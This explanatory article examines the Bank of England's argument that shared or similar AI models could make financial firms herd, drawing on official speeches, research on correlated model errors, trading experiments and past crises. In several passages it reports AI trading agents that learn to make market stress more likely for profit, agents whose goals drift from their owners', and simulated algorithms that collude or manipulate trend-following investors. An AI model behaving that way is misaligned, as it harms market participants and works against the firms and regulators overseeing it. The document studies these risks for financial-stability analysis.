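# The Bank of England's argument that common AI models could cause herding in markets

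## What the Bank of England said about common AI models

The Bank of England, the United Kingdom's central bank, sets interest rates and works to keep the financial system stable. Its Financial Policy Committee (FPC) does much of the stability work. The FPC was created after the 2008 financial crisis and looks for risks to the UK financial system as a whole. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), its members include deputy governors of the Bank, the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (the UK's markets regulator) and Jonathan Hall, a former trader from outside the Bank. A Treasury official attends but has no vote.

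In April 2025 the committee set out its view of artificial intelligence in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). One of its arguments was that if many financial firms relied on the same AI models, or on models built alike, they might take similar positions and react to trouble in the same way, making it worse. A "common model" in this sense can be a product that many firms buy, an open-source component they all download, or a design they arrive at separately.

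### Why careful firms can add up to a fragile system

Most financial supervision is done firm by firm. A supervisor checks whether a bank has enough capital or whether a fund could pay its investors. The FPC exists because the financial system can be unsafe even when each firm passes these checks.

Suppose, for example, that a fund owns £50 million of a certain bond, and buyers take about £100 million of it on a normal day. The fund's risk manager correctly concludes that the fund could sell its whole holding within a day without moving the price much. Now suppose that twenty funds each own £50 million of the same bond and all want to sell on the same morning. Together they are trying to sell £1 billion of bonds, ten times what buyers normally take in a day. Each risk manager did the calculation correctly, but none could see the other nineteen funds' holdings, and they had little reason to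 look for them.

The committee made a similar point more generally, saying that firms may lack the information or incentive to account for how their decisions affect the system when many others decide the same way. An unstable system amplifies shocks instead of absorbing them, and the twenty funds do this even though none of them acts carelessly.

### Two kinds of herding

"Herding" is the usual word for many firms buying or selling the same things at the same time, and it covers two different processes. In one, firms copy each other, as when a fund manager sees rivals selling, guesses that they know something, and sells too. In the other, firms receive the same signal, handle it in the same way and arrive at the same trade independently.

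Copying and a common response may be impossible to tell apart on a price chart, but copying spreads from firm to firm and requires firms to see some of what others are doing. A common response requires no contact between firms, and a firm can be part of one while sincerely believing that it decided independently.

The Bank's argument is mainly about firms responding in the same way. The committee worried that firms might "inadvertently" act together in a way that reduces stability, and the causes it listed (shared models, shared data and similar designs) would operate even if firms could not observe one another. This makes the argument harder to dismiss on the ground that professional investors are too independent-minded to follow a crowd. The argument fails if firms with the same model respond differently, which may happen if they feed it different data, give it different goals or overrule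 it in different ways.

### The claims of April 2025

The committee's best-known claim is that firms trading on more advanced AI could end up "taking increasingly correlated positions" and behaving alike when markets come under strain. Correlated positions are holdings at different firms that gain and lose value together. The committee said this could happen if firms relied on a small number of open-source or vendor-supplied models, if they relied on the same underlying data sets, or if the whole market drifted towards very similar model designs.

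That drift toward similar models deserves more attention than the phrase "common model" suggests. The Bank of England also reported, from conversations with market contacts, that high-frequency trading firms and systematic hedge funds tend to build their models in-house. Separate teams at these firms may still end up with much the same model because they seek the same profits from the same price history, and this is a greater concern for them than a shared supplier.

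Similar positions are dangerous mostly when firms have borrowed to hold them. A fall in price can then force one firm to sell, which lowers the price further and forces other firms to sell too. The committee singled out core bond markets as a place where this would matter, since the wider economy depends on them for finance. Firms could crowd into similar positions even if every firm's AI read the evidence correctly.

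The claim about lending differs because it starts from a mistake. If many banks built their credit models on the same open-source component or data library, and it contained an unnoticed error, they would misjudge the same risk and lend too cheaply to the same sort of borrower. When the loans went bad, several important institutions would take losses together, and they might cut back lending to everyone else or lose the confidence of the people who fund them. The committee compared this with the collective mispricing of risk before 2008. A lending error could sit unnoticed in loan books for years, whereas a trading cascade could be over in minutes or days. A bank that checked its own prices against its competitors' would see nothing unusual.

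The committee also said, in a single sentence, that heavy reliance on AI for key risk decisions could "in principle" affect other parts of a firm's resilience, "such as liquidity preparedness", meaning its readiness for a cash shortage. It did not explain how or give an example, so this is its least developed claim. It could happen if many firms' models underestimated the same demand for cash. The firms would then all run short together and try to raise money by selling the same assets.

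The committee also discusses common models in its passages on outages and cyberattacks. If one widely used model failed, many firms might be unable to make urgent payments, and attackers might exploit a security hole in it against all of them. These risks come from dependence on a supplier or a piece of software. They are not herding, because the firms would lose a service at the same time without having made similar decisions.

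The committee worded almost all of this conditionally. It said that strategies "could" lead to correlated positions, that a shared error "could" cause mispricing, and that the practical implications for markets "are uncertain". It also cited consultations by the International Monetary Fund in which people in the field named herding and market concentration as the top risks of generative AI in capital markets. The consultations are evidence of what practitioners worry about, but they do not measure how alike their models are.

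The committee also gave two reasons why AI might make markets safer. First, firms that make fuller use of their data might manage risk better and be less likely to have borrowed too much when prices move, so fewer of them would have to sell in a hurry, even if their positions were still alike. Second, investment managers might be able to tailor portfolios more closely to each client, which, other things equal, could make the market less correlated. The committee took this second reason from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. The committee did not try to say whether these effects would outweigh the dangers, and it gave no probability for the dangers it described.

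### Where the argument came from

The idea was several years old by then. The committee cited *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), by Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey, and *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2021), by Jón Daníelsson and co-authors, as examples of the wider debate. Gensler went on to chair the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so the concern had an advocate among senior regulators well before ChatGPT drew wide public attention to AI.

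The fullest early statement of the argument from inside the Bank was *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech given at the University of Exeter in May 2024. Hall spoke in a personal capacity and called the analysis an extended thought experiment about "deep trading agents", neural networks that choose and carry out trades themselves. Hall stressed that the risks lay in possible future uses, not in anything then visible in the market.

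The speech has two imaginary characters. "Val" is an algorithm that estimates what an asset is really worth, buys when the price is below that and sells when it is above. "Flo" largely ignores true worth and tries to profit from what other traders are about to do. The herding argument is about Val. Hall granted that a market full of Vals might be as diverse as the human one, for example if they learned from different data or aimed at different time horizons. But Hall's intuition was that over the medium term neural networks would increase correlation and amplify shocks more, because money would flow to whichever design worked best.

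Later summaries tend to omit two details of the speech. Hall pointed out that correlated selling can also come from similar risk limits and stop-loss rules (rules that force a sale once losses reach a set level), so firms with quite different forecasting models could still sell together. Hall also thought it quite possible that AI would first increase diversity and only later reduce it. That may well be right, but it makes the prediction hard to test, because evidence that AI-using firms behave differently from one another today would fit Hall's view as well as the opposite one.

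Flo's case is closer to the copying kind of herding. Hall cited a concern among Berkeley researchers that agents that learn alongside each other may respond to and amplify one another's behaviour. These agents watch each other, and they could do harm even if they don't share a model.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed the subject in an October 2024 speech called *Engaging with the Machine*. According to Finadium's *BoE's Breeden targets leveraged crowded trades for scrutiny as AI progresses*, she started with firms that use the same models and depend on a few AI providers, then turned to trading that grows more correlated. She put the most emphasis on borrowing, because when leverage funds crowded trades, losses can set off a loop of forced selling and falling prices. Hall had been more interested in why independent firms might converge. The April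 2025 paper covers both shared suppliers and independent convergence, and it treats leverage as what makes the resulting similarity harmful.

### The headline about profiting from crises

Many readers learned of the paper through a different claim, that autonomous programs might manipulate markets and intentionally create crises to make money for banks and traders. The Guardian's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit* (2025) opened with this claim on the day the paper came out.

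The committee did write that models might learn that periods of stress are profitable and then act to make such periods more likely. This is almost the same as the story of Flo in Hall's speech. But it is a separate argument from the one about common models. A single powerful model could in theory behave this way whatever models its competitors used, and it would in effect be exploiting instability deliberately. The herding argument does not involve any model benefiting from a crisis. On trading, the committee's executive summary gave correlated positions as its example and left out the idea that models might make crises more likely for profit.

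The first version of The Guardian's story mentioned shared models only near the end, and only in relation to lending, where one error at a common AI provider could leave many firms with more risk than they realised. It did not mention correlated trading positions. It also left out the word "partly" when quoting the committee's comparison with 2008, which made it seem that collective mispricing alone had fuelled the debt bubble. Someone who read only this coverage would have thought the Bank mainly feared scheming software.

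### What officials have said since

In October 2025 Hall gave evidence to the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that oversees the Bank. According to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, a report by Les Commons for the news service MNI, Hall said the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at present. The potential risks included herding and tighter links between important areas such as the trading of gilts (UK government bonds). Hall said the job for now was to watch, which included asking whether the committee itself had got things wrong.

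The MPs accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026) rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter dated 1 April, but gave an assessment close to Hall's. Breeden wrote that the evidence suggested financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI, or AI agents, in a way that would present a systemic risk. An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal, such as placing trades, rather than only giving advice. Breeden added that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly", as more firms planned to use advanced AI.

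By the summer, the argument had come to centre on AI agents. In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June, Breeden (2026) warned that agents which respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility in a stress, and more so if their goals had drifted from the ones their owners gave them. This is herding by common response, without the earlier reference to a shared supplier. Breeden also said that trading firms, for now, mostly kept autonomous AI to lower-risk tasks such as research.

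The press again put the warning more strongly than Breeden had, in The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026) and The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). Breeden used the word "meltdown" once, in a list of safeguards worth exploring, which included a way to limit or halt trading across a market if faulty AI models caused one. The Next Web explained the danger as agents acting identically rather than irrationally, which is a fair account of the herding worry. But it combined two separate remarks. Breeden had said that agents responding alike might add to volatility, and had mentioned a meltdown only in connection with faulty models.

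Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech called "Principals and Agents", which the Bank of England's *Speeches* listing says he gave at a workshop on quantitative finance. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported Hall's warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity, which is the willingness of some traders to keep buying and selling when others need them to. Collusion is a risk associated more with Flo than with Val, so by this point the herding argument was appearing alongside a related one about collusion.

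Later that month, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) described a new FPC assessment of what might happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. The first possibility is the concern from April 2025, with agents in place of models. In the second, agents react to each other, so herding could begin even among firms whose models have little in common.

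## Whether firms using AI end up making the same decisions

The FPC gave three reasons why AI might lead firms to take the same positions: widespread use of a few models, shared data sets, and increasingly similar model designs. A firm that avoids one of these could still be affected by another.

### How two firms reach the same decision

The simplest way for firms to end up making the same decisions is to use the same model. For example, two pension funds might pay for the same language model and, on the morning of a surprisingly high inflation figure, both ask it whether to keep their long-dated gilts. If the model tends to treat one bad figure as the start of a trend, both funds will get the same advice and may both sell. Similarly, two banks might download the same open-source credit-scoring component, which treats irregular income as a warning sign. A self-employed plumber who fails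 one bank's check will probably fail the other's, and could reasonably take the second refusal as independent confirmation of the first.

Shared data can lead firms to make the same decisions even when their models have nothing else in common. If two funds' models read the same news service, a false story reaches both at once. Accurate news can have a similar effect over a longer period. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a stock-trading strategy that uses language models to convert news articles into numbers, then trades on whatever information those numbers add to the usual measures of a company. It raises the concern that as more institutions train agents on the same public news with similar goals, their returns will become more correlated, even though no firm can see another's agent. Because the agents are hidden from other firms, the only demonstration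 is a toy simulation. Song, in *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, reached a similar conclusion about language-model agents that look up documents before they decide.

Firms can also design similar models independently. If two teams try to predict next week's prices from the same twenty years of history, and both score their models by average error, they will tend to keep the same patterns and discard the same noise. When one of those patterns stops working, both models go wrong at the same time. Likewise, if two banks separately discover that people who have just moved house default more often, both will start turning such people down.

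### Hall's argument that variety will shrink

The case for convergence is clearest in Hall's story of Val, an imaginary algorithm that buys what is cheap and sells what is expensive. Val learns from past prices and all readable financial data. During a long calm period, it adjusts to news faster than human traders and earns more. Investors move their money to Val, human value traders lose their funding and leave, and the process reinforces itself. Hall had seen this happen in high-speed trading. Early in Hall's career, traders raced to react to economic releases such as the US jobs figures. By 2024, Hall said, no sensible person believed that a human could reliably make money that way.

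Machines that replace humans could still make different decisions from one another. In Hall's next step, practitioners settle on the best way to set up such a model, and the models become able to process all the available data. The models then no longer differ in design or data, and nobody has a financial reason to back an alternative.

Hall stated some of the assumptions behind this in footnotes. One is that a trained model will nearly always take the action it rates highest instead of experimenting. Another is that a single model will handle both short-term and long-term trades. Both assumptions remove ordinary sources of disagreement, so if they are wrong, decisions are likely to vary more than Hall expected. Hall also noted that AI greatly increases the amount of data produced, which makes it harder for any model to read everything.

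The argument ends with the point that markets benefit from the limits of human traders. No trader can follow all the news or test every theory, so different traders miss different things. Together they are therefore wiser than any one of them, and when a popular theory fails, someone who never believed it may still be willing to buy. If everyone used the same all-knowing model, it would be better informed than any of those traders, but nobody would be left to take the other side of a trade.

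The weakest step in the argument is that firms will agree on a best design. Investors can spend decades moving money towards the best performers without any one method remaining the best, and the Bank's own evidence suggests that this was still the case in 2025.

### Reasons for firms to stay different

The Bank of England reported in April 2025 that no single technique generally beat the others across a range of tasks at the high-frequency trading firms and systematic hedge funds that build their own models. This was true even when the firms compared AI with their older strategies. Firms that used neural networks mostly kept them within fixed rules and under human supervision. In many markets, firms also lacked enough good data to train a model that could trade on its own. Under those conditions, investors have no obvious winner to move their capital to. But the Bank thought neural networks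 might spread over the longer term, and Hall's prediction was also about later years.

There are already signs that the largest models could outperform the rest. The news-trading strategy mentioned above performed better with larger language models. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* reports that its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, was 1.5 with a model of 110 million parameters and 4.1 with a version of Llama 3 that has 405 billion. If larger models keep performing better, firms will want the largest ones, which few organisations can afford to make. However, the test used news from 1996 to 2022, and Llama 3 was trained on text written after most of those years, so it may have benefited from hindsight.

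A trader might object that copying rivals is bad business, because an asset is no longer cheap once everyone has bought it, and the profit lies in seeing something others have missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) summarises a theoretical model by Manish Raghavan that supports this objection. In it, players gain both from being accurate and from being different, so a player may do better with an unusual or noisier model than with the most accurate one available.

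Competition does not always reward firms for using different models. In their 2021 paper *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that each firm can be right to adopt a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own judgement, yet the firms can end up worse off than if none of them had adopted it.

In an invented example, two firms each want to hire one person, and only one of the three applicants is any good. Each firm's recruiter ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, and the recruiters' mistakes are independent. A program that both firms could buy ranks her first 70% of the time. When a recruiter or the program makes a mistake, she is equally likely to come second or third. A coin toss decides which firm picks first.

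If both firms rely on their recruiters, one of them hires the good applicant 88% of the time. If both use the program, the figure falls to 85%, because when the first firm picks wrongly, the second has to work down the same mistaken list, whereas a separate recruiter would have given a fresh opinion. Neither firm has a reason to go back to its recruiter, because each gets the good applicant 42.5% of the time when both use the program, and a firm that switched back alone would get her only 40.5% of the time.

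The size of the program's advantage matters. If it ranked her first only 65% of the time, a firm whose rival used it would do better to stick with its recruiter, as in Raghavan's later model. Lending probably resembles the hiring example more than trading does, since a bank loses nothing immediately by agreeing with its competitors. Crowding reduces traders' profits straight away, which gives them a reason to avoid it. But they can only avoid crowding they can detect, and they cannot see most of their rivals' holdings.

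Firms that share a model may still make different decisions if they have different time horizons. Hall accepted that such differences could help keep a market of Vals diverse. A pension fund and a day trader could ask the same model about the same bond and properly get opposite answers. How much this helps depends on how much of a model's behaviour its user controls.

### Different models, the same mistakes

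Kim and colleagues measured something close to the built-in part. They took 349 language models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another. Two models that are both right will agree, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

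When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the second leaderboard, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% for guessing. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. If a bank had used one of these two models to check the other, the comparison would almost never have exposed an error on the questions both got wrong.

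Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On the second leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy, while sharing a company added only 2 points. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company or architecture added slightly more than accuracy did.

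These tests measure common response, since the models had no contact with one another. They probably overstate the problem somewhat. The researchers acknowledged that some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two sensible people might choose the same one. An exam question also has a right answer that everyone can check afterwards, which is seldom true of a decision to sell a bond.

The researchers then simulated a job market, which is a useful comparison for lending. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a varied set, around 20% got none. If all the firms had used one model, the figure would have been 75%, because they would all have interviewed the same people. Using different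 models therefore prevented most of the shared rejection. Much of it remained, partly because some applicants really were unsuitable.

In this simulation, firms as a group hired the best people when each used a recent model from a different company. Recent models resembled one another more than randomly chosen ones did, but their extra accuracy more than made up for the lost variety. Among the arrangements with language models, hires were worst when all the firms used a single randomly chosen model. The good result for recent models may not carry over to trading, because hiring has no equivalent of a market price that falls as more firms make the same choice.

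*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested seven language models in a setting closer to trading. It gave them a range of market scenarios with varying information and averaged five answers from each model per scenario. Any competent trader will buy an asset priced well below its worth, so the analysis removed the part of each model's behaviour explained by the gap between price and worth, then compared the rest. The more capable two models were, the more similar their remaining behaviour was. Coming from the same provider made no statistically significant difference.

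Seven models give only 21 pairs to compare, so a real effect of sharing a provider could easily go unnoticed. Still, the result for capability agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding and supports Hall's intuition that better models will be more alike. A regulator who only counts the industry's suppliers could therefore miss much of the similarity between models.

### Whether AI traders copy one another

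The best-known experiment on AI and herding seems to be evidence against the Bank's argument. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a laboratory game that the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals. They replaced the professionals with four language models: two versions of Claude, one of Llama 3, and Amazon's Nova Pro.

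The game has one asset, with a starting price of 50. In the simpler version, the asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is correct 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A trader who ignores the signal and follows the majority is herding. In a second version, there is only a 15% chance that the asset's value has changed. The traders with signals know whether it has, but the market maker who sets the price does not. The price therefore reacts too slowly to earlier trades, so following the crowd can be profitable.

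The models copied other traders less than the professionals did. They followed their own signals in 61% of decisions in the simpler version of the experiment and 97% in the other, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The professionals herded in about 5% or 6% of decisions, and the models never did. When the models traded against their signals, they went against the crowd.

Part of the reason was that the models could overlook what earlier trades revealed about the asset's value. In one game described in a later version of the work (Hansen and Lee, 2026), four of the six previous traders had bought and the price stood at 62. One of the Claude models said that on a bad signal it would value the asset at 30 and sell, but it based that value on the signal alone. Given the earlier purchases, the asset was worth 83 on average, so the model should have bought. When the researchers gave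 the models extra guidance on maximising profit in this version of the game, the models herded in 47% of decisions. A trading firm would presumably give its models similar guidance. The four models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones might recognise when herding is profitable without help.

All of this concerns copying, the kind of herding that worried the Bank less in April 2025. Hansen and Lee said their definition was narrower than the one in recent debates about AI, and they left it to others to study the effects of everyone using similar models. In their game each trader has a separate signal, so models that follow their signals will often trade in different directions. If they all had the same signal, they would trade in the same direction. In the second version of the game, three of the four models always followed their signals, while the professionals did so only about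 half the time. On a shared signal, those three models would have herded more closely than the professionals.

AI traders may not often have separate signals. In conference comments on the paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, which share its title, Liu pointed out that almost all the information available to AI is public, and asked what would then count as a private signal. A fund's model may have access to the fund's own client orders or research, but a general-purpose model that reads the news has little information that its competitors lack.

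The results contain some evidence of variety. In the simpler version of the game, Llama 3 followed its signal 98% of the time and the older Claude model only 37%, so two firms with different suppliers would often have made different trades. Wording also mattered: when Hansen and Lee used green for good news and red for bad, the models followed their signals almost every time. When they swapped the colours, the figure fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the models did the exact opposite of what both signals implied. This suggests that firms could get different behaviour from one model by wording its instructions differently. But a confusingly worded public announcement could mislead many models at once.

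Language models also disagreed in a simulated run on an investment fund, where each investor has more reason to withdraw if others are withdrawing. *Ex Machina* found that the models broadly understood the game, but that their differing beliefs made them coordinate less. Investors run by Q-learning, a much simpler trial-and-error method, did move together and tended to withdraw too early. Trading firms use several types of AI, so a finding about one type may be wrong for another.

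The Bank is mainly concerned about behaviour in a crisis, on which there is little laboratory evidence. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment had yet tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress.

### Why collusion is a different problem

Trading algorithms can also learn to cooperate, and people sometimes cite this as proof that AI trading systems herd. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a few traders know what an asset is worth and use Q-learning to decide how aggressively to trade on that knowledge. If they compete, they trade aggressively and the price soon reveals what they know. If they all trade less aggressively, each makes more money. The algorithms learned to do this without communicating or being told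 to.

The algorithms came to trade cautiously in two ways. Where there was little random trading and prices were slow to reflect the asset's worth, they learned to trade gently until the price strayed too far from its expected level. They then all traded aggressively, which lowered everyone's profits and worked something like a threat. In noisier markets the cause was a flaw in how they learned. An aggressive strategy that had bad luck looked worse than it was, so the algorithm dropped it and never corrected the mistake. A strategy that had good luck stayed in use until the luck averaged out. Over time mostly cautious strategies survived, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity".

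Colluding traders benefit from one another's restraint, but firms that herd usually get worse prices because they are all making the same trades. The damage also differs. Dou and colleagues found less liquid markets and less informative prices when traders colluded, whereas the Bank feared that herding firms would rush to sell at the same time.

Collusion and herding overlap. Every trader in the simulation used the same algorithm with the same settings, and in the noisy markets they all learned to trade less because they shared the same flaw, which is a kind of common response. Dou and colleagues say that this sameness makes collusion easier, though it is not strictly necessary, and that firms using similar foundation models could be coordinated through them as if through a shared supplier. Common models might therefore make collusion more likely, but a simulation in which algorithms learn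 to trade less cannot show that they would all sell in a crisis.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a paper from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, describes a more aggressive version. Its simulated AI traders can plan ahead, and they trade alongside investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. The AI traders learn to push the price together until these trend-followers join in, then close their positions at a profit. This resembles the behaviour of Flo, Hall's other imaginary algorithm, and it makes the market much more fragile when there is enough trend-following. The trend-followers do the herding in this market, and they need not be using AI.

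## How similar decisions can enlarge a shock

If eighty funds own the same bond, that similarity can do harm when the price drops and some of them have to sell, even if they all still think the bond is a good investment. Until then, they can own it for years without causing problems.

### How a fire sale works

Funds often have to sell because they have borrowed. Leverage is the value of a firm's assets divided by its own capital, so a fund that bought £100 million of bonds with £10 million of its own money and £90 million of loans has leverage of 10. If the bonds lose value, the fund still owes £90 million, so the whole loss comes out of its own capital and its leverage rises.

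Lenders and risk managers usually set a limit on leverage. A fund that breaches its limit sells bonds to repay some of its debt, and the sale pushes the price down a little more. The lower price raises leverage at every other fund that holds the same bond and pushes some of them over their limits, so they sell too, in a process called a fire sale.

The following example is illustrative and uses a linear approximation. It assumes that each sale moves the price in proportion to its size and ignores that the funds' holdings shrink as they sell.

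Suppose every fund is like the one above and always keeps its leverage at 10. Bad news lowers the bond's price by 1%. Each fund now has £99 million of bonds and £9 million of capital, so its leverage has risen to 11. To return to 10, it has to cut its holding to £90 million by selling £9 million of bonds, nine times its £1 million loss.

Suppose also that selling £100 million of the bond lowers its price by 0.1%. Twenty funds sell £180 million between them, and the price falls another 0.18%. That makes them sell about £32 million more, which lowers the price by a further 0.03%, and the rounds soon become too small to notice. The price ends up about 1.2% lower. With eighty funds, the first round of selling lowers the price by 0.72%, the second by 0.52% and the third by 0.37%. By the time the selling stops, the price has fallen about 3.6%.

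The general formula is:

total fall = first fall / (1 − k), where k = (leverage − 1) × total holdings × price impact per pound sold

Here k is the size of each round of falling prices as a fraction of the round before.

| Funds holding the bond | Leverage | k | Total fall after a 1% shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.18 | 1.2% |
| 80 | 10 | 0.72 | 3.6% |
| 80 | 5 | 0.32 | 1.5% |
| 80 | 1 (no borrowing) | 0 | 1.0% |

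Going from twenty funds to eighty makes the part of the fall that the funds themselves cause almost twelve times as large. With a hundred funds, k would be 0.9 and the total fall 10%, enough to wipe out a fund that started with leverage of 10, although the approximation is no longer very reliable at that point.

Common models affect this calculation only through the number of funds that hold the bond. Eighty funds that bought it for different reasons would push the price down just as far as eighty that used the same model. Evidence that two AI models give similar answers therefore matters here only if it means that more money ends up in the same holdings. Borrowing matters just as much. A fund with no debt has leverage of 1, which makes k zero, so it can keep the bond when the price falls. In practice, it might still sell if its investors wanted their money back or if it had a rule to sell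 after losses.

Hall suggested that convergence could also raise leverage. As more money goes into one strategy, firms need to borrow more to maintain their returns, so total holdings and leverage in the formula would rise together.

### LTCM and the dispute over common risk limits

Hall had seen something like this as a young trader. In the mid-1990s Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel prize winners, was doing so well that banks and other funds hired mathematicians to look for similar profits. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 and the Russian one of 1998 ended the boom. LTCM almost collapsed, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, coordinated a rescue. Hall said a market run by a single all-knowing model would be "1998 all over again".

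The firms caught up in the crisis had similar trades. Some critics argued that the firms also had similar risk limits, which made them sell together. The limits relied on value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed. Suppose a bank's VaR is at its limit of £10 million. If prices begin to swing twice as much, the VaR of the same portfolio rises to about £20 million, and the bank has to sell about half of it to get back to the limit, even if it has not lost any money. When many banks do this at once, their selling makes prices swing more, and VaR rises again.

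VaR had spread quickly. In one international sample of banks and securities houses, the share reporting VaR figures rose from 5% in 1993 to 98% in 2001 (Jorion, 2007, *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk*). From January 1998, international rules let banks calculate VaR with their own models, but regulators fixed the main settings: a ten-day horizon, a 99% confidence level and at least a year of past data. Banks could therefore use quite different software and still follow much the same rule.

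Persaud's *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge* (2000) warned about the combination of herding investors and risk management that reacts to market movements. In a simple version of the problem from Institutional Investor's *mass in motion*, a small rise in an asset's volatility sets off alarms at a handful of institutions with large holdings, and they all begin to sell.

Jón Daníelsson, whose later work on AI the FPC cited, made a related criticism with several co-authors in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001), a reply to proposed international rules on bank capital. They objected that the rules treated risk as something that happens to banks, although banks' own reactions create part of it. They said VaR could cause crashes that would not otherwise occur. In separate work, Daníelsson argued that statistics from calm periods give little guidance in a crisis, because they reflect traders'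 behaviour, which changes when a crisis comes. LTCM had this problem too, because its VaR calculations, as Hall pointed out, left out periods of high volatility such as 1987.

Jorion tested the criticism on eleven large US banks. If they had held similar positions, the capital charges that regulators based on their VaR should have risen and fallen together. Between 1998 and 2003 the average correlation between changes in these charges was −0.033, where 1 would mean they moved in step and 0 that they were unrelated. The average correlation between the banks' trading revenues, measured from 1995, was 0.163. Jorion concluded that the argument about VaR and similar positions had no empirical support.

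That conclusion goes too far for the crisis itself. The banks' combined charge rose by only 4.5% in the third quarter of 1998, but VaR depends on the size of a bank's positions as well as on volatility. The charge could have risen so little because volatility jumped and the banks sold, as the critics said, a possibility Jorion acknowledged. It was also the only quarter in the whole period in which the banks as a group lost money on trading. The two banks with the largest trading operations, JP Morgan Chase and Bank of America, had a revenue correlation of 0.709. Quarterly figures also don't show what happens within a few weeks, and Jorion had too few of them to study extreme periods separately.

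A VaR limit that makes a bank sell in a crisis also stops it from taking on so much risk beforehand, so abolishing common limits would not necessarily make markets safer.

Jorion argued that a common risk limit causes a cascade only if most of the firms start from similar positions. Otherwise one firm can sell to another with little effect on the price. Firms that used a common AI model only to set their risk limits might therefore do little harm. If they also used it to choose their investments, they could end up with similar positions and similar reasons to sell.

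### The quantitative funds in August 2007

On 7 and 8 August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds suffered enormous losses while the stock market as a whole hardly moved. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which are practically impossible under the usual statistical assumptions. A week later, press reports put the funds' losses for the month at 5% to 30%.

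These funds used computer models to buy some shares and bet against others, a balance meant to protect them from general market movements. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, proposed that a large fund or bank trading desk had sold a portfolio of this kind in a hurry, perhaps because it needed cash to cover losses on credit investments. The sale moved the prices of shares that the other funds also held. Those funds lost money and cut their own positions, which caused further losses, and the funds whose portfolios most resembled the first seller's suffered most. Much of the price movement reversed on Friday 10 August, but funds that had already sold missed part of the recovery.

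The funds had similar holdings because they had used similar methods. They had also been borrowing more because competition was reducing the profit on each trade. Few people realised how crowded the strategy had become. Khandani and Lo did not think the algorithms had broken down.

A year later, in a second paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) examined about 805 million share trades from that summer. They traced the main wave of selling to the morning of Monday 6 August and found signs that market-makers, the traders who normally offer to buy and sell, had started to pull back on 8 August. In terms of the bond example, each pound sold began to move the price more while the funds were still selling. Khandani and Lo had originally believed that some people in the industry knew what had happened, but by 2008 they thought that even those directly involved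 might not have known everything.

The August 2007 losses are the closest precedent for the FPC's concern that firms might separately build very similar models. But the evidence is indirect. Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' positions, so they simulated simple trading strategies instead, and they called their explanation tentative. The losses fell almost entirely on quantitative funds, and most of the price movement reversed within days. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that funds with similar models can inflict heavy losses on one another than that they would damage the wider economy.

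### The mispricing of credit before 2008

If the first seller in August 2007 needed cash to cover credit losses, the episode was an early effect of the 2008 financial crisis, which the Bank of England used as a precedent. Before 2008, lenders and investors had collectively underestimated the risk of certain debts, particularly those that banks had repackaged into securities, and had charged too little for taking it on.

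The shared mistake caused the first losses, but the crisis grew so large because leverage multiplied them. In their second paper, Khandani and Lo cite the economist Markus Brunnermeier's estimate that the expected losses on mortgages were about as large as those from a 2% or 3% fall in the US stock market, a fall that is not especially rare. Brunnermeier argued that falling prices and rising volatility led lenders to demand more collateral, so firms that had borrowed had to sell, and prices fell again.

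This precedent supports the FPC's claim about lending better than its claim about trading. It shows that many institutions can make the same mistake about credit for years without noticing. It is weaker evidence about shared models, because a bank with its own independent model might have made the same mistake.

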